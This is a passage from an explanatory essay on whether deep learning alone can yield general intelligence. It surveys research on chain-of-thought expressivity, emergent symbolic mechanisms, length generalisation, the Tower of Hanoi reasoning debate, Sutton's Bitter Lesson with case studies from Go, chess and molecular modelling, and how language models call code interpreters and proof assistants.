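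Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the calculations run in parallel, but the same parallelism makes each pass shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design would have similar limits, which they call a potential weakness of scaling. This would be a serious objection to the scale-only position if models had to answer in one pass.

### Writing the steps down

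The limit no longer applies once a model can read its own output. In a chain of thought, the model can write CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA. Each line depends only on the line before it and the next swap. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that one or two layers are enough to compute it.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. If the number of steps grows as the logarithm of the input's length (about ten steps for 1,000 tokens), the model gains almost nothing. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can track the cups and do anything else that a machine with fixed memory can do. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary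 computer can solve in polynomial time, including sorting a list, solving a set of linear equations and checking whether simple if-then rules are consistent.

The proof shows how to choose weights that make a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction moved. To find the symbol currently under the machine, the transformer adds up all the past movements to get the machine's position. It then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

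Since a computer can run a rule engine, a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can in principle run one too. This answers the objection that such networks cannot represent symbolic procedures. The proof idealises the network by using a form of attention that averages equally over the best matches, whereas real models use a smoother function called softmax. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report a newer result that a transformer using softmax can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of its chain of thought.

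The amount of computation may still be prohibitive. For an input of 1,000 tokens, *n*² steps means a million tokens of reasoning and *n*³ means a billion. More importantly, the mathematicians chose the weights in these proofs instead of training a network to learn them.

### Practice at combining words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni studied whether training can teach a network to combine familiar parts. They made up a small language in which "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" meant a green one, and "fep" meant to repeat the previous symbol three times. Someone who sees that "dax fep" gives three red circles should be able to work out that "wif fep" gives three green ones. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then got about 81% of the new phrases exactly right.

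Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 short exercises in which the words and grammar kept changing. If they had trained it on only this one language, it could have memorised what each word meant. Instead, it had to work out the meanings from the examples in each exercise. This is meta-learning, in which a network practises generalising from a few examples across many related tasks. After training, the network answered about 82% of the phrases correctly. Its mistakes were much like people's, partly because the researchers had included human-like mistakes in its training answers.

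The result weakens the argument from systematicity, since a standard network with no built-in variables learned to recombine words about as well as people do. On an established test in which a word appeared in new combinations, it was wrong less than 1% of the time. But it got every item wrong on a test that required longer outputs than it had produced in training, so it had not learned a procedure for combining parts that worked at any length.

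### Attention heads that work like variables

Correct answers alone can't show whether a model uses a rule or a large stock of patterns, so researchers have begun to examine the calculations inside. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama3-70B, an open Meta model with 70 billion weights, on a written version of the "ga ti ga" patterns that Marcus played to babies. A prompt might contain "fox lamp fox" and "rain cup rain", followed by "salt door". The rule is ABA, so the right continuation is "salt". Under the rule ABB, it would be "door". They drew the words at random from the model's vocabulary, so associations between particular words couldn't help. The model got 95% of the problems right.

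Each layer of a transformer runs attention several times in parallel with different weights, and each of these is called a head. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that appear to solve the problem in sequence:

- In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within an example and replace each one with its role, A or B.
- In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads work out from the earlier examples which role comes next.
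- In the late layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

The last step is what a program does when it looks up the value of a variable. A correlation between a head's activity and a word's role would not prove that the model uses the role, so Yang and colleagues intervened. They wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Fox" comes last in both "fox lamp fox" and "lamp fox fox", but it is an A in one and a B in the other. They copied a head's output from one prompt into the other and measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the other rule's answer. If a head represented only the word "fox", the copy should have made no difference. A fairly small set of heads had the predicted effect, in the predicted order. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule and exchanged the words. The effect of that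 exchange appeared in later layers.

This is good evidence that learning to predict text can produce something like variables without anyone designing them. But the rule was very simple, and the model still got one problem in 20 wrong, while a one-line program would get them all right.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained much smaller networks on the same kind of problem to find out when these mechanisms appear. They calculated the average difference between a network's internal numbers for role A and role B. They then added that difference to the network's internal numbers as it worked on a problem and measured the flip rate, which is how often its answer changed to the one required by the other rule. A high flip rate means the network has a general representation of the role and uses it to choose the answer.

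| What Li and Webb varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 100: 5% | 500 or more: near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The last row matters most for judging language models. When every token always had the same role in training, a network could succeed by memorising the roles. It scored near the maximum on new problems of the same kind, so an ordinary test could not have shown whether it had learned the rule or memorised the roles, but its flip rate was close to zero. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tokens which had always been A became B. Networks trained on 100 tokens failed, whereas networks with a larger vocabulary passed.

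The architecture mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb removed the features of the transformer that seem most useful for handling symbols, including its use of the same weights at every position. The flip rate stayed at 100% for two of the three modified designs and at about 90% for the third. Even a plain multilayer network without attention developed the same signs of symbolic processing. This counts against the view that engineers must build variables into the design. It is compatible with Marcus's example of the network that never saw a binary number ending in 1, because that network's training data lacked the variety that Li and Webb found necessary. For some of the less diverse data sets, the flip rate also rose sharply when training continued long after a network passed its tests. A network may therefore start with a shortcut and later replace it with something closer to a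 rule.

### Symbols in the training data

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, written by Lake, Webb and three other researchers in August 2025, argues that neural networks now show the main abilities that cognitive scientists once took as evidence of symbols in the human mind. Networks recombine familiar parts and also produce new structures. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. After suitable training, networks can also learn rule-like concepts from a few examples, as people do.

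The five researchers conclude that such behaviour can no longer show that human thought runs on symbols. Symbolic systems may still describe the problem a mind has to solve, just as aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift without describing feathers or muscles. Neural networks would then explain how brains find approximate solutions. AGI doesn't depend on this claim about people, but if brains do approximate symbolic reasoning with neural processes, a trained network presumably could too.

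They also admit that the networks acquired these abilities only from data that symbolic systems generated. The data include human language, computer code, mathematics and, in the meta-learning experiments, made-up grammars. Developers may also use symbolic programs to check answers during training. Defenders of built-in symbols can fairly say that people supplied the structure through the data instead of the program.

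That doesn't count against deep learning on any of the three readings of "alone", because all of them concern what does the computing. Children also learn from language, and schools teach them arithmetic and logic. But people learn language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large models train on trillions of tokens, at least 10,000 times as many. Networks trained on the amount of language a child hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. People must also have invented arithmetic and formal logic without textbooks on either. So the admission is a good argument that brains have a better way of learning, as Sutskever suspects. It is a weaker argument that AGI needs a rule engine, since developers can use the textbooks and code that now exist.

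*Whither symbols* also acknowledges that learned mechanisms can be brittle. One well-studied circuit lets a language model complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but small changes to the sentence structure stop it from working. Changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can alter a chatbot's response to a dangerous request, even though they don't change what the user is asking for.

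### Longer problems than in training

Neural networks that can handle 30 swaps often fail on 60, though most programmers would expect a correct procedure for 30 to work for 60. Chain of thought doesn't always help. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They examined which procedures a transformer could learn from short examples with a guarantee that the procedures would also work on much longer ones. Their analysis uses an idealised learner that chooses the simplest transformer consistent with all the examples up to a certain length.

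A model with a fixed vocabulary and the usual methods of marking each token's position provably has no guarantee of learning a general procedure from shorter cases unless the problem is in TC⁰, even if it learns from complete chains of thought. Weights exist that track five cups through any number of swaps, but such a model isn't guaranteed to find them. Most of the extra power that chain of thought provides in theory therefore disappears when the model has to learn the procedure from shorter cases.

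The difficulty comes from copying long strings with repeated items and from finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. When copying, the model can lose its place. Kraus and colleagues solve this by attaching a unique marker, such as a number, to each item, which they call a signpost. As an example of the second operation, suppose a chain of thought records the position of a light switch many times. To tell whether the light is on, the model must find the last entry among many identical ones. If the chain instead records only changes, such as "off to on" and "on to off", the model can count each kind of change, which works for a chain of any length. A switch that started off is now on if there has been one more change to on than to off.

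With both methods, and a supply of signposts that grows with the problem, the same idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine, including on inputs longer than its training examples. Kraus and colleagues checked this on small transformers with 25 million weights, trained on problems up to length 30 and tested up to length 60. On the five-object task, signposts let the model generalise to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved generalisation further. On the simpler task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, recording changes was enough to reach twice the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed.

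Kraus and colleagues also gave three open language models, from Alibaba, Mistral and Meta, worked examples with signposts, then tested them on problems of up to 30 items. This generally improved the results, most of all on the longest problems. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than the best of 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about the current frontier. The more lasting finding is that the way a model writes down its steps can determine whether a procedure generalises. Reinforcement learning might find good formats by itself, but the researchers designed theirs by hand and didn't test that. They also admit that it is hard to say what it would mean to record changes in most real problems.

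### Apple's puzzles and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports the best-known failure of reasoning models on longer problems. It tested the models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

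Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its chain of thought switched on, solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) almost every time. Its accuracy fell sharply at around eight disks (255 moves), and it failed at ten (1,023 moves). It also failed a river-crossing puzzle with only three pairs of travellers, which has an 11-move solution. Apple's researchers suggested that larger versions of this puzzle were rare in its training data. They also found that as problems approached the difficulty at which the models failed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had room for longer ones. When the prompt included the full method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same number of disks.

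Many critics of deep learning took this as proof that the models don't reason. Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which named a Claude model as co-author. He argued that long solutions exceeded the number of tokens the models were allowed to write, and that their output sometimes gave this as the reason for stopping. He also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, because the boat held only three people. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves, models could handle 15 disks. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

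His objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but it doesn't explain the failures with three pairs. His objection about length explains only the largest Hanoi puzzles. At ten tokens per move, ten disks take about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Apple allowed Claude, while 13 disks take about 82,000. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which made length much less of a constraint, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. On river-crossing puzzles that had solutions, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

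The "collapse" on the Tower of Hanoi is also less mysterious than it sounds, because a constant error rate per move can produce a steep drop. A model that made each move correctly 99.5% of the time, whatever the number of disks, and never repaired a mistake would complete five disks in 86% of attempts, seven in 53%, eight in 28% and ten in fewer than 1%. The success rate falls steeply because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A rule engine avoids this because its error rate per step is practically zero.

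If this is the main cause, a lower error rate should delay failure, and better checking should delay it much longer. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They divided the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves, asked a language model for each move several times, and accepted the answer that led by a large enough margin. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The researchers supplied the method, and ordinary software divided up the work and counted the votes, so the model didn't solve the puzzle unaided. But the result shows that a system can be almost error-free even if one of its components sometimes makes mistakes.

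### How reliable a general intelligence has to be

Newer models have also become more reliable at logic. On the syllogisms that Dong and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 Turbo at best got both the judgement and the explanation right in 46.9% of its answers, compared with bests of 82.4% for GPT-4o and 93.4% for GPT-5. The smaller GPT-5-nano was much worse at explaining its answers. When the syllogisms used ordinary words, it judged 97.7% of the forms correctly but got both the judgement and the explanation right for only 62.5%.

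Neither those results nor the tests by Kraus and colleagues include GPT-6 Astra or its competitors from the second half of 2026. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, many of which contain computer-checkable proofs, are more recent evidence. One invalid step makes such a proof fail, so the system that wrote the proofs can sustain long, exact arguments at least some of the time. But successful proofs don't show how many attempts failed, and a proof assistant can reject the failures before anyone reads them.

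People, the usual standard for AGI, make mistakes too. Lake and Baroni's participants got about a fifth of the phrases wrong after studying the examples. Very few people could write out the 1,023 moves for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a slip, even if they knew the method. Readers also lose track of grammatical sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". To match people, a network must make few enough errors for the work and be able to detect and correct most of them.

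Correcting mistakes can make up for much of a model's unreliability. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task in about 37% of attempts. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, it will complete the task in about 90%. This works when mistakes are mostly slips, like moving a disk to the wrong peg. It works much less well when the model has learned the wrong procedure, because it will probably make the same mistake when it checks its work. For example, Li and Webb's networks that memorised each token's role would have kept giving the wrong answer on repeated attempts after the roles were reversed.

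The stronger objection to learned reasoning is that a model may follow a shortcut that looks like a rule until conditions change. Neither theorems about chain of thought nor high scores on familiar problems can rule this out for a particular model. But Li and Webb's results suggest that more varied training reduces the danger, and they found no need to build symbols into the network. A learned procedure that fails occasionally could be good enough for general intelligence if it fails no more often than people do on unfamiliar work. That error rate would still be too high for payroll or an aircraft's control system, but people use software for those calculations, and a network can too. Whether a network that relies on such software still counts as deep learning alone is a separate dispute.

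## Where learned systems replaced hand-built ones, and where they did not

Supporters of deep learning also argue from history. Researchers have repeatedly built their knowledge of a subject into a program, and a system that relied more on computation has then overtaken it. Sutton's (2019) essay *The Bitter Lesson* turned this record into the best-known argument against building knowledge in, using examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in each of these fields did hand over a great deal to learning, but they also kept more hand-built parts than the essay mentions.

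### What Sutton's argument needs

Sutton bases his argument on the price of computation, which he expects to keep falling exponentially. He says that knowledge researchers build into a system helps at first, but later stops helping and can even hold the system back, while search and learning keep improving as computation grows. He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery and leave out their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

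Sutton's argument against built-in knowledge requires that such knowledge lose its value as systems grow, or get in the way. Cheaper computation alone isn't enough. Suppose built-in knowledge makes a program as good as a rival with ten times the computation. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year as the year before, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the rival needs a little under six years to reach the first program's starting level. But the first program's owners can buy the cheaper computation too, and if the knowledge is still worth a factor of ten, they are as far ahead as before.

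The essay does not simply favor networks over symbols, because it also recommends search, which means working through possible moves, plans or proofs to find a good one. Search was a standard method of symbolic AI decades before deep learning became practical, and people usually write the search procedure themselves. Chollet's search for short programs uses computation as Sutton recommends, although people choose its first building blocks. Sutton also does not regard language models as a clear success for his view. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they use enormous computation but also a great deal of human knowledge, and that systems learning from experience might overtake them.

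### Go

A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go programmers also had no good formula for judging who was ahead. They hand-coded useful patterns to reduce the search, but for decades their programs stayed far below professional level.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that changed this. One network, which DeepMind first trained on about 30 million positions from human games, proposed moves. Another estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A hand-written tree search used the proposals to choose which lines of play to explore and the estimates to compare them. AlphaGo then played the move the search had explored most often. It beat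 the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015. DeepMind removed more of the human contribution from each successor.

| Program | Result | What DeepMind removed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, 4–1 | hand-written judgement of positions | tree search, rules, human games, input features such as whether a stone can escape capture |
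| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0 | human games and special input features | tree search, rules, the symmetry of the board |
| AlphaZero (2018) | won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero | the symmetry of the board | tree search, rules |
| MuZero (2020) | slightly higher rating than AlphaZero | the rules, inside the search | tree search, a working game to practise on |

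AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because its search produced better moves than its network did. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B 10%. The search looks ahead, finds that B leads to stronger positions and spends 70% of its effort there. Training then moves the network's probability for B towards 70%, which makes the next search better. Training also moves the network's estimate of who is ahead towards the actual winner of each game. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days to reach the level of its 100–0 victory.

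Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change how good the position is for each player, so AlphaGo Zero's designers got eight training examples from every position. They gave this up in AlphaZero because chess and the Japanese game shogi lack the symmetry and they wanted one method for all three games. AlphaZero still won most of its games against AlphaGo Zero. MuZero learned its own model for predicting the results of moves, so its search no longer used the rules. It still needed the real game during training to learn which moves were legal and who had won.

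All four systems used tree search. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. DeepMind had replaced almost all the human knowledge of Go in its programs, but it kept a search procedure written by people.

### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Sutton presents this as a victory for massive search over human understanding, and Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. But its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, explain in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it evaluated those positions using about 8,000 features. They set many of the weights by hand, and grandmasters helped them prepare its openings. Sutton's account understates how much Deep Blue's builders, like the researchers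 he describes as losing, relied on human chess knowledge.

Stockfish, an open-source program, was among the strongest hand-built chess programs when AlphaZero played 1,000 games against it. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, but its network evaluated each position much better and directed the search to better moves.

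In version 12, released in September 2020, Stockfish's developers added a learned evaluation, using a small network that had originated in computer shogi. The network's inputs record which piece stands on which square, so most moves change only a few of them. The program updates the first layer's sums for those inputs instead of recalculating them all, which makes the network fast enough to use in millions of positions a second. The developers reported that the new version would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor. By version 16.1, in February 2024, they had deleted the hand-written evaluation but kept the conventional search, including many rules about which moves it can safely skip. Since 2020 Stockfish has usually beaten Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, in the main computer championship.

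In 2024 Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tried removing the search as well. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to judge chess moves in a single pass, without looking ahead. According to their paper, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

The researchers took ten million human chess games and used Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in each position, which produced about 15 billion labels. At a twentieth of a second per label, this would have taken one processor 24 years. The transformer therefore learned to approximate the results of Stockfish's search. When it was winning easily, it tended to switch from one plan to another, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the transformer's best moves. The experiment shows that a network can learn much of what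 a search finds, but not that it could have found the same things without a search to learn from.

### Speech, vision and translation

In speech recognition, statistical systems had overtaken systems built on hand-written knowledge of words and sounds long before deep learning. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) described neural networks that replaced the part of those statistical systems that matches short stretches of sound to units of speech. This cut the share of wrong words in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%, but the systems still used a pronunciation dictionary. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, needs no such dictionary, but it still receives sound divided into frequency bands that engineers modelled on human hearing.

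The turning point in vision was the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had five guesses at what a photograph showed. The network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered was wrong 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up was wrong 26.2% of the time. Learned features replaced hand-designed ones, such as descriptions of the edges around a point, but people still chose to use convolution, which reuses the same weights across the picture.

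In 2016, Google replaced its translation system with one built on a single neural network. Wu, Schuster and colleagues reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that human raters found 60% fewer errors on average in the new system's translations than in the old system's, in a test on simple, isolated sentences. The old system had also learned from translated texts, but engineers had divided the work among separate components, such as one for translating phrases and another for reordering them. The network replaced these components, though a hand-written formula still helped choose among its candidate translations. In speech and translation, then, deep learning mostly replaced older kinds of learning, along with the structure that people had imposed on them.

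### Instructions written for language models

Greg Brockman gave a more recent example in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), published in the newsletter Stratechery on 4 September, the day after Astra's launch. During the year, OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written "skills", instructions that showed its models how to do things the company's way. Brockman said a number of these were "actually now net negative" for Astra's performance, because the model could find better approaches than those his colleagues had written. He also said Astra could operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, which reduces the need for engineers to write a separate connector for each program.

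This is the pattern that Sutton describes, but Brockman gave no measurements and was promoting a new model. He also advised people to keep writing such instructions, which he compared to training wheels, and to build "deterministic infrastructure" and controls around the models. OpenAI had let a model spend a month optimising the design of its Jalapeño chip and did not fully study the changes, because conventional checks could verify that the design was still correct. Brockman was also impressed by how far models had come by writing notes in a simple scratchpad, when two years earlier people would have said they needed very long contexts. The skills were probably closer to an employee handbook than to a rule engine, since a network had to interpret them, so the fact that some became unhelpful is weak evidence about whether AGI needs symbolic machinery for exact reasoning.

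### Brooks's reply

Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in the frame, and he thought that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Sutton had himself written that vision networks use "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Such invariances are symmetries, which he lists among the things researchers should not build in.

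Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google tested something close to this in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They cut pictures into squares and gave them to a transformer almost as if they were words. With about 1.3 million training images, the transformer did a few percentage points worse than comparable convolutional networks. When the researchers first trained it on about 300 million images, it did slightly better than the best of them, with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet against 87.5%. Brooks was right that learning what convolution provides takes a lot of resources, but Google had enough for the more general design to do better.

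Brooks also accused Sutton's side of "sleight of hand". He argued that people had stopped writing knowledge into programs but now put it into the choice of network, the training method and the labels on millions of examples. One driving system had read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. People avoid this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and Brooks thought that labelling enough pictures to teach a network about colour would be just another way of building in that knowledge. His description fits the chess transformer well, because its 15 billion labels came from a program whose search people had written. AlphaGo Zero is a poor fit because it needed no human labels or games, although it did depend on rules that allowed unlimited practice and always determined the winner.

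He also objected that self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computation, 125 times as much as a human brain, and that Moore's Law was slowing. The amount of computation used kept growing, but mainly because companies spent more on it. At the growth rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, spending would multiply about 9,500 times in ten years. Sutton's argument depends on computation becoming steadily cheaper, and investment is a much less reliable source of growth. If investment growth slows, built-in knowledge that saves computation will stay useful for longer.

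### Built-in symmetry at larger scales

Physical symmetries test Sutton's argument better than chess knowledge does, because researchers can build in a law that is exactly true and measure how much it helps at different scales. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is equivariant if its outputs always change in this way: f(g·x) = g·f(x), where *g* is the rotation. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples in many orientations. If Sutton is right, the advantage of building in the symmetry should shrink as training grows.

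*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting how solid objects would move and collide. The equivariant transformer was better by a similar factor across a thousandfold range of computation. It also learned more from limited data, but the ordinary transformer could close that gap if trained for long enough on randomly rotated copies of the examples. The comparison by computation slightly favors the equivariant design, because two models with the same calculated amount of computation could differ by up to ten times in training time. Both transformers were also built to treat each object as rigid, which had substantially improved results in early tests.

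Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grew with computation. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict molecular energies and forces, and fitted a scaling law to each. In these laws, error is proportional to computation raised to a negative power, so an exponent of larger magnitude means faster improvement.

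| Network | How it represents geometry | Exponent | Error left after 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | raw positions, no built-in rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 52% |
| EGNN | ordinary vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 45% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 31% |
| eSEN | more detailed quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 16% |

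Neither training the basic network on rotated copies nor penalising it for breaking the symmetry improved its exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that developers should not leave a network to discover such symmetries, especially at scale.

Other work on the same problem suggests the opposite. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that networks without built-in rotational symmetry matched the accuracy and speed of the best equivariant ones after training on large datasets. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a general-purpose transformer that learned the symmetry through its training objective. It also notes that AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of biological molecules, has no explicit equivariance. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had left ordinary transformers out of their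 comparison because training became unstable at larger sizes, so part of the gap they measured may exist because their basic network was weak. They also used only models that fit on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

Designers can build in energy conservation as well as rotational symmetry. Some networks calculate the forces from a predicted energy, which guarantees that energy is conserved, while others predict the forces directly. *Pushing the limits* found that direct prediction often gave worse results in practical use, even when its test scores were equal or better. Networks could therefore do without built-in rotational symmetry on this task but still perform worse without built-in energy conservation. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial that discusses Sutton's essay, accordingly rejects blanket advice either to enforce symmetry or to leave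 it out.

Knowledge that is exactly true may be different from the kind Sutton had in mind. A chess programmer's rule that a bishop is worth three pawns is wrong in many positions, so a program that must obey it will eventually make bad moves. The rule that a molecule's energy doesn't depend on which way it faces has no exceptions. The extra mathematics needed to build this symmetry into a network runs less efficiently on present chips and can make training harder, but it never forces the network towards a wrong answer.

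We also can't tell from these studies what would happen at the size of a modern language model. Brehmer and colleagues' largest training runs used about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/59,000 of the computation used to train Chinchilla. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised designs for data such as tables, graphs and molecules. He found no study that scaled up both kinds of model together and measured whether the gap between them closed.

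In the clearest experiment Rezaee reviewed, other researchers removed the language models from three forecasting systems. The remaining networks predicted better in most comparisons across 13 datasets, with up to a thousand times less training and running time. He also reports a result that favours general methods, in which a transformer trained on 1.1 billion molecules, written as strings of text, beat networks designed for molecular graphs on several tasks. Rezaee screened the papers alone and 40% of them were preprints, but his finding that researchers often move specialised structure to another part of a system agrees with Brooks.

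Most of the specialised systems in these comparisons are neural networks. Their success counts against the idea that scaling up one general design is always best, but it gives little support to rule engines, because an equivariant network still counts as deep learning on the all-neural reading.

### How far the record supports a forecast

Sutton chose his examples in 2019, when methods that relied on computation had already beaten hand-built ones in all of them. He did not count the fields where such methods had lost or where nobody had tried them on a large scale, so we can't use his examples to estimate how often to expect the same result. He also set no deadline. Computers took almost 20 years longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess, and in any of those years a supporter of his view could have said that computation needed more time.

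Results since 2019 are a fairer test of Sutton's argument, because he could not have selected them. Three support it: transformers overtook convolutional networks on ImageNet, Stockfish's developers deleted their hand-written evaluation rules, and DeepMind left explicit equivariance out of AlphaFold 3. The results for molecular forces are mixed, and in forecasting the general-purpose model did worse.

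The winning systems also had unusually good conditions for learning. Go has a clear winner and allows the cheap, unlimited practice that Vinyals contrasted with real-world tasks. Speech, vision and translation had large collections of recordings, photographs and texts that people had already transcribed, labelled or translated. By contrast, a company considering a merger gets one attempt, waits years for the result and never finds out what would have happened otherwise. Language models have partly weakened this objection, because predicting the next word turns almost any text into training data, including text about mergers. But a written account of a decision rarely shows how the alternatives would have turned out.

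The record is a good reason to expect learning to replace hand-written knowledge of how to do a task wherever data or reliable rewards are plentiful, but a poor one to expect it to replace search procedures, simulators and checking software. DeepMind kept tree search in all four of its Go programs, and Stockfish's developers kept theirs after replacing all the hand-written code it used to judge positions.

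## Whether a neural network that calls symbolic tools counts as deep learning alone

Engineers wrote tree search into DeepMind's Go programs, and it ran on every move. Without being told to, a current language model can write a program in the middle of a problem and have ordinary software run it. Only the neural-core reading, one of the three readings of "alone", allows this. The disagreement is partly about the word, but experiments can also show how much of the work the network does and how much it could do without the software.

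### What happens in a tool call

Suppose a user asks for the sum of the digits of 2¹⁰⁰. The number has 31 digits, so working it out in text is slow and invites slips. The model can write one line of Python instead:

`sum(int(d) for d in str(2**100))`

The model runs inside a harness, software that manages its context and tools. When the model marks a passage as code, the harness pauses the model, sends the code to a Python interpreter and adds the output, 115, to the model's context. The model then continues predicting tokens.

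Here the network chose the method and wrote the program, and the interpreter did the arithmetic. Nothing checked whether the program answered the question. If the network had written `2*100`, the interpreter would have returned 200 without an error.

A proof assistant divides the work differently. In Lean, this line states and proves that the order of addition makes no difference for natural numbers:

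`example (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The claim comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. The proof here just cites a fact in Lean's library. If the model had cited the matching fact about multiplication, Lean would have rejected the line, and the harness would have returned the error message so that the model could try again. The network has to find the argument, and Lean checks it. (Lean also has automatic procedures that fill in routine steps, so the division isn't perfectly clean.)

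### Marcus's claim of vindication

In July 2025 Gary Marcus published an essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, about new reasoning models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. He argued that such models increasingly rely on symbolic tools like code interpreters to overcome the limits of pure language models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A Python program has the variables that Marcus thought networks lacked. xAI's own figures also supported his argument, since Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields.

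The usual reply to the claim that calling symbolic tools makes a network a hybrid system is that an accountant with a calculator doesn't have a hybrid mind. She knows which numbers to divide and what the result means, and she could do the division by hand. This reply is good if the network could also do the work without its tools, and poor otherwise.

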